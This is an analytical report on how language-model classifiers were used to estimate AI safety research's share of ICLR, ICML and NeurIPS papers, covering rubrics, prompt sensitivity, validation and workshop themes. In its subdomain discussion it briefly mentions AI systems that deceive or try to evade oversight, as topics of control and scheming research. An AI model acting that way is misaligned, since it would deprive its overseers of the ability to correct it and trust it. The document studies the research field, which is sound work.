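Tracking a topic with a fixed definition requires applying it to every paper, and few people have time to read 70,000 abstracts. In 2026, two projects used language models instead. The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public database, labelled every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. Silva and Oduro labelled main-track papers from ten conferences, including the same three. Both projects found that safety's share of accepted papers rose from under 1% in 2020 to over 6% in 2025.

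### From rubric to label

Researchers first write a rubric that defines each class and sets rules for borderline papers. They then give the model a prompt containing the rubric and a paper's title and abstract. The model returns one class, usually with a short justification. Unlike a keyword search, the model can use context to distinguish a word's different meanings, which is why Silva and Oduro chose this method.

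Their rubric limits AI safety to research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Many papers fall near the edge of that definition, so they added rules such as these:

| Subject of the paper | Class |
|---|---|
| Attacks on language models or agents | AI safety |
| Attacks on narrow vision models | Reliability and explanation |
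| General insight into how models represent or reason, even from toy models | AI safety |
| Explanations for people affected by a decision | AI ethics |
| Extracting training data from a language model | AI safety |
| Training methods that preserve privacy | AI ethics |
| Social bias in language models | AI ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a frontier-safety problem |

Rules like these can create part of a trend. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers on attacks every year, and the number that target language models instead of vision models rises from 10 to 90. The safety count would gain 80 papers even though the total number of attack papers hadn't changed.

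Silva and Oduro labelled the papers in two rounds, which cost about 81% less than using their longest prompt on every paper. In the first, a screening round, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash assigned all 69,290 papers to classes, with instructions to choose safety or ethics when the class was unclear. It put 3,172 papers in safety and 5,202 in ethics. Another version of the same model then assessed those 8,374 papers using a prompt of about 4,100 words, which included worked examples of difficult cases. It rated the safety or ethics concern in each paper as a side note, a goal equal to others or the main goal. Removing the papers where the concern was a side note left 2,182 safety papers.

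Like the language-model check that Roytburg and Miller used, the second round could remove papers but not add them. If the second model flagged a paper as belonging in another class, Silva and Oduro recorded this but left the class unchanged. Finally, the model assigned each remaining paper to a subdomain, a narrower topic within its class.

### The Tracker's results

The AI Safety Research Tracker uses almost the same four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. DeepSeek V4 Flash classified 55,794 papers by title and abstract and labelled 2,328 (4.2%) as safety. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored, on a seven-point scale, how central safety was to the paper.

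| Year | Tracker: accepted papers | Tracker: safety papers | Tracker: safety's share | Silva and Oduro: safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | Not covered |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 0.7% for 2021 and 2022 together (calculated) |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | See 2021 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
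| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | Not covered |

The Tracker's share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, its sharpest proportional rise. Authors had submitted the 2024 papers before OpenAI released o1-preview that September, so reasoning models can't have caused that rise. Since then, the share has risen by about two percentage points a year.

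The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML because NeurIPS takes place in December. The Tracker found similar shares at all three conferences, so omitting NeurIPS probably makes little difference in itself. But NeurIPS has the latest submission deadline of the three, so if safety's share is still growing, adding its papers would raise the figure.

The Tracker describes the rise since 2019 as roughly 25-fold. That multiple depends heavily on the 2019 count of nine papers. If the model had missed another nine that year, the increase would be about 12-fold. The rise of eight percentage points would barely change, so it is the more reliable measure.

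The two projects' shares are close, but they are not independent measurements. Silva and Oduro labelled 40,885 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and the Tracker has 41,114 from the same conferences and years. Both projects used DeepSeek models, and all 17 of the Tracker's subdomains are among Silva and Oduro's 19. If these models tend to mislabel a certain kind of paper as safety research, both projects could have made the same error.

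### What Silva and Oduro set out to show

Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety, as its leading institutions define it, leaves out harm to Black people, and that AI can't be safe while anti-Blackness goes unaddressed. They set out to make this argument rather than to map alignment research. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented all humanity.

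They therefore expected that research on racial harm would not appear in the venues that publish safety research, that safety researchers would rely more on measurements of models than on evidence from people, and that papers would describe racial harm as bias and not as a safety problem. They also specified what results would contradict each expectation.

They based their definition of safety on the safety frameworks of leading AI developers because they wanted to examine the definition that determines which risks companies act on. This definition is narrower than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which also covers malfunctions and risks to society as a whole. They put general improvements in reliability in a separate class to keep them out of the safety count.

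They acknowledge that race research counts as ethics partly by construction, because they assign most work on social bias to that class. They therefore added measures that don't depend on the assigned class, such as the words an abstract uses for racial harm. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms.

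The narrow definition lowers the number of safety papers but doesn't by itself explain their growth. The bigger limitation for tracking alignment topics is that Silva and Oduro recorded a lot about race, harm and evidence, but nothing that would distinguish papers on RLHF from papers on RLVR.

### Subdomain totals

The two lists of subdomains are so similar that their totals can be compared directly. The Tracker's figures cover 2019 to 2026, and Silva and Oduro's cover 2020 to 2025.

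| Subdomain | Tracker | Share of its safety papers | Silva and Oduro | Share of their safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | 761 | 34.9% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting malicious inputs) | 298 | 12.8% | 127 | 5.8% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12.3% | 422 | 19.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | 124 | 5.7% |
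| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 164 | 7.0% | 113 | 5.2% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% | 11 | 0.5% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% | 18 | 0.8% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% | 19 | 0.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% | 14 | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations (theory of how agents reason and decide) | 27 | 1.2% | 37 | 1.7% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% | 21 | 1.0% |
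| Control | 9 | 0.4% | 2 | 0.1% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% | 6 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% | 3 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% | 1 | Under 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% | 1 | Under 0.1% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | No such category | | 91 | 4.2% |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | No such category | | 13 | 0.6% |

The projects differ most clearly on attacks. The Tracker has slightly more papers on adversarial robustness than on red-teaming, whereas Silva and Oduro have over three times as many on red-teaming as on adversarial robustness. In both projects, the two subdomains together make up 25% of safety papers. The models seem to have found a similar share of research on attacks but split it differently, so a trend in either subdomain alone would reflect the rubric as much as the research. The projects also differ on how interpretability's share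 has changed over time.

Control is the study of how to prevent harm from an AI system even if it is trying to evade oversight. The Tracker found only nine papers on control in eight years, and five on model organisms. This is partly because safety researchers publish much of their work in workshops, preprints and blog posts. But Delaney and colleagues included preprints and company websites, and still found no control papers from three leading companies up to July 2024.

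Assigning each paper to only one subdomain may have reduced these counts further. A paper on monitoring an untrusted model could count as either monitoring or control, and moving nine of the 53 monitoring papers would double the total for control. A paper that trains a model to deceive people in order to study deception could count as either model organisms or scheming. With totals this small, relabelling a few papers could make a topic appear to rise or fall.

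Neither list has a subdomain for reward hacking or preference learning. Papers on these topics probably fall under alignment training, scalable oversight or other headings, so the totals can't show a shift between the two.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) warns that small changes to a prompt's capitalisation, punctuation or word order can sometimes reduce a model's accuracy from excellent to little better than chance. It recommends labelling part of the data with several paraphrases of the prompt and comparing the results, which it suggests can be a quick way to judge reliability without a full validation.

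*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) measures how often a model repeats its labels when given the same prompt again and how often it keeps them when the prompt is reworded. The paper notes that a highly stable classifier can still be wrong, so stability alone isn't enough for counting papers. For example, a model that always mistakes conservative reinforcement learning for AI safety would pass both tests.

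*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that labels changed even between prompts with the same meaning. Taking a majority vote across several prompts made the labels more stable, but some still changed. Settings other than the wording can matter too. Roytburg and Miller gave their model eight papers at a time, all from the same conference, so a paper's label could have depended on the other papers in its batch.

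In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how such choices affect conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 language models, producing 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, most of which compared groups of texts, and checked the conclusions against those from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smaller ones about half the time.

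Baumann and colleagues also found that choosing among the models and a handful of prompt paraphrases could produce a false finding for 94.4% of hypotheses with no real effect. Yet the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of error. These results are compatible because no style of prompt was reliably better than the others, and trying several gave a researcher several chances to get the desired answer.

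Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold of statistical significance and became rarer as the real difference grew. The tasks did not include sorting research papers by topic, so the 31% doesn't apply directly to either project. But the pattern suggests that safety's rise from 1.5% to 8.3% is much more reliable than a small change in one subdomain.

### Abstracts written to sound like safety

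A language model that labels papers from only their titles and abstracts relies on how authors describe their own work. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a model's general capabilities, so capability improvements can be presented as progress on safety. If an abstract describes a more accurate model as "safer and more trustworthy", the labelling model may classify the paper as safety research.

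Authors have more reason to mention safety as the subject becomes more popular, so the classifier's precision could decline from year to year, which would exaggerate the growth of safety research. Silva and Oduro's second round offers some protection because it removed 31% of the papers screened as safety. But it used the same abstracts, so it couldn't catch authors who convincingly presented safety as their main goal.

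*Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) includes a prompt for a model to rate, from 1 to 10, how much an abstract exaggerates the paper's results. The prompt supplies only the abstract, but checking the claims properly would require the full paper.

### Changing the model between runs

If researchers switch models partway through a series, they can't tell whether a change in the results comes from the papers or from the new model. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post, describes a database of close to 4,000 papers labelled by Anthropic's Claude. Its author started with Opus 4.6 and switched to the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, which labelled about 70% of the papers. The switch does little harm to a search tool, but it could create a false trend in a count by year if the two models labelled different proportions of older and newer papers.

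Services that label papers continuously face this problem whenever they change models. *The Guardrail*, a website that uses Gemini 3 Flash to sort new arXiv papers every day, would have to relabel its whole archive to keep the months comparable. The Tracker used one model for all eight years, and Silva and Oduro used the same model for every year in each round, so neither has this problem yet. When the Tracker adds NeurIPS 2026, it will need to use DeepSeek V4 Flash again or relabel everything.

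### Rubrics written after the topics appeared

A rubric written today reflects today's view of the field. Silva and Oduro based their safety subdomains on research agendas published in 2025 and applied them to papers from as early as 2020. Similarly, *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* defined 62 subfields based on ICLR's evolving research areas and used language models to classify papers from earlier years that had no such labels.

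Using one list for every year keeps the categories the same, but the list may fit recent papers better than old ones. In the Tracker, research on scheming and deception, monitoring, and dangerous-capability evaluations grows from almost zero. Much of that growth is probably real, since language models have become far more capable. But some earlier researchers may have studied similar problems in simpler systems and described them in terms the rubric doesn't cover. The classifier would then miss a larger share of the relevant papers from earlier years, making the growth look steeper than it was. ETO's classifier was built in 2023, so it may fit recent papers less well than older ones.

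Researchers could test for this by writing a second rubric from agendas published in 2019 or 2020 and applying it to every year. If both rubrics showed the same trend, the choice of categories would probably not explain it.

### How well each project checked its labels

Neither project has published its classifier's precision or recall. The Tracker has also published no accuracy figure for its labels and no measure of their agreement with human readers. Its developers revised the prompt until they considered the classification fair by their own criteria, but this does not show how often the final version was wrong.

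| | Tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a second model | None reported | Samples of 400 and 454 papers |
| Human check | No results reported | One author judged 131 disagreements between models |
| Precision and recall | Not reported | Not reported |
| Prompts, code and labels | Public | Promised once the paper is accepted |

Silva and Oduro repeated their labelling with Gemma 4, a model from a different family, using the same prompts. After they weighted the samples to represent the whole corpus, the models agreed on 98% of screening decisions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. The final count of 2,182 depends on a second label, whether safety or ethics was central enough for a screened paper to stay, and the models agreed on this less often, at 85%. Kappa for this label was only 0.46 because 77% of the screened papers stayed, so chance alone would produce much of the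 agreement.

One author then judged the 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the original label in 96 cases, or 73%. The author upheld only 12 of the 30 disputed labels from the screening. The other 18 were all papers that DeepSeek had kept and the author would have dropped. The sample included 200 papers that DeepSeek had kept, so at least 9% of them did not belong. The second round may have removed many of these mistakes, as Silva and Oduro intended. But nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, and both models could have been wrong about some of them.

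Relying on a single human judge also leaves some doubt. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) used one person to check a model's labels for 191 papers and acknowledged that this can't distinguish the effects of an unclear rubric from those of one person's habits. That person worked without seeing the model's labels, to avoid being influenced by them. Silva and Oduro don't make clear whether their judge could see the models' labels.

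Safety may be an especially difficult label. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had one author and two language models label the same 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language technology. The models matched the author on more than 90% of all decisions, but kappa for "machine ethics and safety" was 0.53 and 0.51 for the two models, the lowest of six topics. Only 20 papers received that label, so a model that never used it would have been correct on about 86% of the 144 papers. Accuracy can therefore be high even when a model performs poorly on a rare topic.

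Silva and Oduro also tested whether their cautious screening had caused the growth. In every year, the share of papers in the final safety count was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the share after screening, and they conclude that the trend does not depend on the screening. This holds for the rise in percentage points, but not for the growth multiple. The final share rose 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%, but adding back the 1.5 to 2 points gives a rise from roughly 2% to 8%, or only about fourfold.

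As a final check, they compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. They had given the same label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as ethics, but to only 27% of those labelled as safety. They attribute most of the gap to their own narrower definition of safety, so this comparison supports their ethics labels much more than their safety labels.

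A constant false-positive rate could explain very little of the Tracker's upward trend. In 2019, its model labelled nine of 2,701 papers as safety, so even if all nine were mistakes, the false-positive rate was only 0.3%. In 2026, it labelled 8.3% as safety. False positives could explain much of that increase only if their rate had risen sharply, for example because far more abstracts now discuss language models and their risks.

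Anyone could test this, because the Tracker publishes its rubric and the model's reasoning for every safety paper. It has only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022, so one person could read all the abstracts. For each later year, a random sample of 100 safety papers would measure precision to within about ten percentage points. The best place to look for missed papers is the class for truthfulness, reliability and explanation, because the Tracker's developers describe its border with safety as fuzzy.

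## Workshop themes at NeurIPS and ICLR

The Tracker counted only main-track papers, as did Silva and Oduro. NeurIPS and ICLR also host workshops, which are smaller, usually day-long meetings on a single theme. The list of workshops is another record of what interests researchers, and it is short enough to read without a classifier.

### How conferences choose workshops

Researchers who want to run a workshop send the conference a proposal that sets out a theme, the invited speakers and the organising team. Reviewers assess the proposals, and the workshop chairs make the final choice. They reject most proposals, largely because the venue has limited rooms.

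| Meeting | Proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Not stated | 63 | Not stated |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 477 | 102 | 21% |
| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |
| ICLR 2026 | 151 | 40 | 26% |

The number of workshops depends mostly on how many a conference has room for. ICLR doubled its total in 2025 because it gave workshops two days, according to *Workshops at ICLR 2025* by Sui, Alquier and colleagues. In 2026, it received 24% more proposals but again accepted 40 (ICLR, 2026). NeurIPS made room for 102 by spreading its workshops over Sydney, Paris and Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). A topic's share of the workshops is therefore more informative than the number it has.

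Even the share depends on what the chairs want. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*, Salim, Han and colleagues (2024) wrote that they had received many strong proposals on large language models but could not accept them all, because they wanted a balance of mainstream and emerging topics. Suppose proposals on agent safety rise from five one year to 20 the next. Chairs who want balance might accept two in the first year and three in the second, so the list of workshops would show much less growth than the proposals did. The same policy can exaggerate interest in a new topic if the chairs reserve a place for it when few people have proposed it.

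The policy also changes from year to year. ICLR (2024) relied first on reviewers' rankings, then tried to balance theory, applications and multidisciplinary work. In 2025 the chairs favoured teams with links to the Asia-Pacific region, where the conference took place. In 2026 they tried not to accept several workshops with the same topics, speakers or organisers.

A small network of organisers can also strongly influence workshop themes. NeurIPS lists 18 organisers for a 2025 workshop in Mexico City on socially responsible and trustworthy foundation models. Three of them, Dawn Song, Xuefeng Du and Manling Li, each helped organise a different workshop on agents at ICLR 2026, so those three workshops are only partly independent evidence of interest in agents. NeurIPS has since limited each workshop to eight organisers and each organiser to two proposals.

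### What workshops publish

Each accepted workshop that takes papers issues its own call for them. Many of these papers are short, and most do not appear in the conference's proceedings. *WANT @ NeurIPS 2023* (2023), the call for a workshop on training neural networks efficiently, allowed either four or nine pages and made submissions non-archival. *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, the call for a safety workshop at ICLR 2026, had the same two lengths and the same non-archival policy. Such a policy usually leaves authors free to submit the work to a conference or journal later.

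A workshop on remote sensing at ICLR 2026 offered some authors journal publication. The *Non-Euclidean Foundation Models and Geometric Learning Workshop @ NeurIPS 2025* welcomed both new and recently published work, which adds to the risk of double counting.

### Workshops as an early signal

ICLR's *Call for Workshops* describes workshops as informal venues for work in progress and future directions. Organisers can therefore propose a theme before anyone has finished a study of it. At NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024, the main part of a proposal was at most three pages long.

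Workshop papers are also more recent than main-track papers at the same meeting. NeurIPS 2025 required main-track papers by 15 May and suggested a workshop paper deadline of 22 August, 99 days later. ICLR 2026 suggested 30 January for workshop papers, 128 days after its main-track deadline. The gap is smaller for workshop themes, because both conferences required workshop proposals about two weeks after main-track papers.

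Reasoning is one test of whether workshop organisers pick up topics early. NeurIPS 2024 accepted a workshop called "System-2 Reasoning at Scale", named after the psychological term for slow, deliberate thinking. Proposals were due on 7 June, and NeurIPS (2024) had announced the accepted workshops by August. The organisers therefore chose the topic before OpenAI released o1-preview that September and can't have been responding to it.

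The interest was not entirely new, since a workshop on mathematical reasoning was already in its third edition at NeurIPS 2023. The First Workshop on Efficient Reasoning, held at NeurIPS 2025, was a clearer response to reasoning models. Its description named o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and it aimed to make such models more efficient to run.

A workshop's theme can also change while its name stays the same, so reading only the titles can miss a shift in research. VerifAI, a series on combining generative AI with formal methods for checking correctness, focused on code generation at ICLR 2025. ICLR describes the special theme of the 2026 edition as building verifiable tasks and environments for reinforcement learning, which the organisers link to the recent emphasis on large-scale post-training. Reasoning models are produced with this kind of training.

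Some workshops take up topics that are already popular in the main track. The organisers of the Representational Alignment workshop counted 303 papers on their subject among the submissions to ICLR 2024, 443 in 2025 and 688 in 2026, and cited this growth in their description. The workshop is about how closely the internal representations of AI systems and brains resemble each other, so "alignment" in its title doesn't refer to AI alignment.

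### Alignment and safety workshops by year

None of the conferences' announcements breaks down proposals, accepted workshops or workshop papers by topic. Sui and colleagues give an expected total of 3,685 paper submissions for ICLR 2025, based on the organisers' own estimates, but no figure for safety. The table below is therefore an illustration, and anyone who disagrees with the coding can change it. It uses these rules:

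- A workshop is included if its title refers to the safety, security, alignment, trustworthiness, responsible development or interpretability of AI models or agents.
- Workshops on fairness, privacy, regulation or general reliability are left out. So are those limited to one field of application, such as medicine, science or robotics, and one on quantum machine learning.
- Each workshop can have any of six topics: preference learning or human feedback, reasoning, reward hacking, agents, interpretability, and oversight, which includes monitoring and auditing.
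- A topic counts if the title or description mentions it, however briefly.

Only the NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026 lists include descriptions, and a few of their entries have none. The last column shows topics that appear only in a description. ICLR 2024 is not coded.

| Meeting | Workshop | Topics in title | Topics only in description |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | Backdoors in Deep Learning | None | Title only |
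| | XAI in Action (explainable AI) | Interpretability | Title only |
| | Multi-Agent Security | Agents | Title only |
| | Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research | None | Title only |
| NeurIPS 2024 | Red Teaming GenAI | None | Title only |
| | Pluralistic Alignment | None | Title only |
| | Responsibly Building Next Generation of Multimodal Foundation Models | None | Title only |
| | Interpretable AI | Interpretability | Title only |
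| | Safe Generative AI | None | Title only |
| | New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning | None | Title only |
| | Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents | Agents | Title only |
| | Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research | None | Title only |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Lock-LLM (preventing unauthorised use of models) | None | None |
| | Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI | None | Title only |
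| | Mechanistic Interpretability | Interpretability | Title only |
| | CogInterp (interpreting cognition in models) | Interpretability | Reasoning |
| | Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models | None | None |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems | None | Title only |
| | Trustworthy AI Evaluation | None | Title only |
| | Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond | Agents | Title only |
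| | Interpreting Agent Behavior | Agents, interpretability | Title only |
| | Interpretability as a Science | Interpretability | Title only |
| | Foundations of Language Model Security | None | Title only |
| | PALM (personalised, aligned, long-term memory) | None | Title only |
| | Trustworthy AI for Good | None | Title only |
| | Interpretability for Discovery | Interpretability | Title only |
| | Can We Trust the Judge? | None | Title only |
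| | Child Safety in AI | None | Title only |
| ICLR 2025 | Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment | None | Title only |
| | Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications | None | Title only |
| ICLR 2026 | Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond | Agents | None |
| | Principled Design for Trustworthy AI | Interpretability | Agents, reasoning, oversight |
| | Lifelong Agents: Learning, Aligning, Evolving | Agents | None |
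| | ReALM-GEN (preference-aligned generative models) | Preference learning | None |

Twenty of the 34 titles mention none of the six topics. Interpretability appears in eight, agents in six and preference learning in one. Oversight and reward hacking appear in none, and the descriptions don't mention reward hacking either. Papers on reward hacking could still have gone to workshops on safe generative AI or agents, since the subject may be too narrow to fill a day. Pluralistic Alignment probably attracted papers on human feedback, although its title doesn't mention the subject.

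The title of Principled Design for Trustworthy AI yields one topic, and the workshop's description adds three more. If someone coded NeurIPS 2025 from descriptions and NeurIPS 2026 from titles, some topics could seem to decline only because there was less text to code.

At NeurIPS, the number of workshops in the table fell from eight in 2024 to five in 2025, even though safety's share of main-track papers was rising. The cause could be fewer proposals, tougher competition or chance, and only a list of rejected proposals could show which.

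### Reasoning and agents across all workshops

Most workshops on reasoning and agents are not in the table, because their titles don't mention safety. A search of every title on the same lists gives a fuller picture:

| Meeting | All workshops | In the safety table | "Reasoning" in title | "Agent" or "agentic" in title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 58 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 56 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
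| NeurIPS 2025 | 63 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 102 | 11 | 6 | 23 |
| ICLR 2025 | 40 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ICLR 2026 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The share of NeurIPS workshops on agents rose from 6% in 2025 to 23% in 2026, by far the largest change of any theme and too large for a few borderline titles to explain. But only two of the 23 titles on agents at NeurIPS 2026 also meet the rule for safety. Most of the others concern building agents or using them for tasks such as drug research, office work and medical imaging.

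The share of workshops on reasoning rose earlier and by less. At NeurIPS it has stayed between 6% and 8% since 2024. None of the 21 workshops with "reasoning" in the title is in the safety table.

"Post-training" first appears in workshop titles in 2026, in three at NeurIPS and one at ICLR. NeurIPS hosted workshops on instruction tuning in 2023 and fine-tuning in 2024, which are both forms of post-training, so the change may be partly in terminology. The titles also don't show whether preference learning or RLVR attracted more interest.

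### One workshop under two rules

The Agents in the Wild workshop, held at ICLR in April 2026, covered the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI agents. Its organisers wanted to develop methods for deploying agents safely. Classifying workshops by the problem they address puts it under safety, while classifying them by the kind of system they study puts it under agent engineering, along with workshops on agents' memory.

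The same choice affects Lifelong Agents, a workshop on agents that keep learning and stay aligned with human values. A third ICLR workshop, Agentic AI in the Wild, is even harder to classify. It covered hallucinations (false or implausible outputs) in agents that make a series of decisions without constant human oversight. The table omits it because its title refers to reliability, but many researchers would consider unreliable agents a safety problem.

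The next table classifies the workshops at every meeting under three rules. The first treats all workshops with "agent" in the title as engineering. The second is the rule used above. The third also counts workshops on reliable agents, which adds Agentic AI in the Wild at ICLR 2026 and two workshops at NeurIPS 2026.

| Meeting | Agents count as engineering | Safe agents count as safety | Reliable agents count too |
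|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 3 (5.2%) | 4 (6.9%) | 4 (6.9%) |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 7 (12.5%) | 8 (14.3%) | 8 (14.3%) |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 5 (7.9%) | 5 (7.9%) | 5 (7.9%) |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 9 (8.8%) | 11 (10.8%) | 13 (12.7%) |
| ICLR 2025 | 2 (5.0%) | 2 (5.0%) | 2 (5.0%) |
| ICLR 2026 | 2 (5.0%) | 4 (10.0%) | 5 (12.5%) |

At ICLR, the number of safety workshops stayed the same between 2025 and 2026 under the first rule, doubled under the second, and grew by a factor of two and a half under the third. Three workshops on agents account for the entire increase. At NeurIPS, the choice of rule matters less. Under all three, there were more safety workshops in 2026 than in 2024, but they made up a smaller share of the total.

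Agents in the Wild also shows why editions of the same series shouldn't count as independent signs of interest. Its organisers called the ICLR edition the first dedicated venue for its subject, although NeurIPS had hosted Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents 16 months earlier. By December 2026, the series will have reached its third edition, at NeurIPS. Counting each series once, in the year it began, would show when new groups of organisers took up a topic, while counting every edition shows how many workshop slots the conferences gave it.

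## How definitions and categories change the answer

Estimates of safety's share of AI research in the table below range from under 1% to over 6%. The two highest cover only 2025, and the studies also defined safety differently and counted papers from different venues.

| Source | What counts as safety | Total | Years | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Robustness, interpretability, reward learning | 1.9 million papers in AI clusters | Up to 2021 | 0.8% |
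| Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) | Broad, including bias and explanations | AI articles in English | 2017–2022 | About 2% |
| ETO | Same | About 1.84 million AI articles in English | 2019–2024 | About 3% (calculated) |
| Roytburg and Miller | Broad, but separate from ethics | 102,329 papers from twelve venues | 2020–2025 | 2.8% (calculated) |
| Silva and Oduro | Narrow, mainly highly capable systems | 69,290 papers from ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 3.1% (calculated) |
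| Silva and Oduro | Same | 20,160 papers from ten conferences | 2025 | 6.4% |
| The Tracker | Frontier safety and misalignment | 12,249 papers from three conferences | 2025 | 6.1% |

### Years, definitions and venues

The other figures average several years in which safety's share was rising. In Silva and Oduro's data, 2025 accounts for 29% of all papers but 59% of the safety papers, so safety's share in 2025 is about twice its share over the full six years.

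Comparing the Tracker and ETO over the same years reverses which one has the higher share of safety research. From 2019 to 2024, the Tracker labelled 1.9% of accepted papers as safety, while ETO's figures put the share at about 3% of AI articles.

The best way to isolate the effect of a definition is to apply two definitions to the same papers. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that came from Roytburg and Miller's safety category. Their own screening put these papers in the following classes:

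| Silva and Oduro's class | Share of the 1,882 papers | Papers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% | 583 |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |
| AI ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

The papers in the reliability class, which make up 43% of the disagreements, reflect a real difference in definition, because Roytburg and Miller count robustness and verification as safety. The 604 papers in general machine learning are harder to attribute to a definition. Silva and Oduro think these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense. If so, many of them are false matches that even a broad definition of safety should exclude.

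Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition than Silva and Oduro but found a slightly smaller share. Roytburg and Miller's data lack the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, and their keywords may have missed relevant work. A broader definition doesn't guarantee a larger share when the venues, years and methods also differ.

The definition also affects the lowest estimate. Three of Toner and Acharya's eight clusters cover robustness, largely adversarial examples, and contain about 40% of the papers. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, most attacks on image classifiers would count as reliability research. Removing the three clusters would lower the estimate from 0.8% to 0.5%.

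The choice of venues affects the share of ethics papers much more than the share of safety papers. In 2025, the three ethics conferences supplied only 2.3% of the papers Silva and Oduro counted. Excluding those conferences lowers the ethics share from 6.0% to 4.2% but leaves the safety share at 6.4%. Safety papers therefore outnumber ethics papers by 6% across all ten conferences and by 50% at the seven machine-learning and language conferences.

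Leading conferences also seem to publish proportionally more safety research than the rest of the AI literature. Silva and Oduro classified 1.8% of the papers at those seven conferences from 2020 to 2024 as safety research. Adding fairness papers, many of which ETO counts as safety, would raise this to roughly 3.4% if they made up their usual 40% of ethics research. ETO also counts work on robustness and explanations, so its definition would probably give a still higher share at these conferences, compared with about 3% for AI research as a whole.

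### The conflict over interpretability

The studies also seem to disagree about whether interpretability is becoming more prominent in safety research. In the Tracker's data, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's data, 55.9% of the safety papers from 2020 belonged to the group for interpretability and understanding, but only 32.5% of those from 2025 did.

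Differences in the papers collected from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are unlikely to be the cause. Both projects have 3,669 papers from these conferences for 2020, 4,998 for 2022 and 6,619 for 2023. The totals differ by 298 papers in 2021, one in 2024 and 70 in 2025.

Silva and Oduro also included seven other conferences, five of which met in 2020. Two of those five, ACL and EMNLP, specialise in language technology, where researchers often study how models represent words and grammar. Silva and Oduro count such work as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent information or reason. Toner and Acharya had to judge similar work in a cluster on language processing. They estimated that 16% of its papers were relevant to interpretability, but found it hard to distinguish these clearly from the rest.

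The extra conferences may therefore have raised interpretability's early share, but they probably don't explain the whole conflict. The Tracker found 26 safety papers at its three conferences in 2020, and Silva and Oduro found 34 at all of theirs. If both projects found 26 at the three shared conferences, Silva and Oduro's other conferences added eight. Even if all eight were about interpretability, the shared conferences would still have 11 interpretability papers. Silva and Oduro's groups for attacks and defences, alignment training, and safeguards and evaluations had only about six papers combined.

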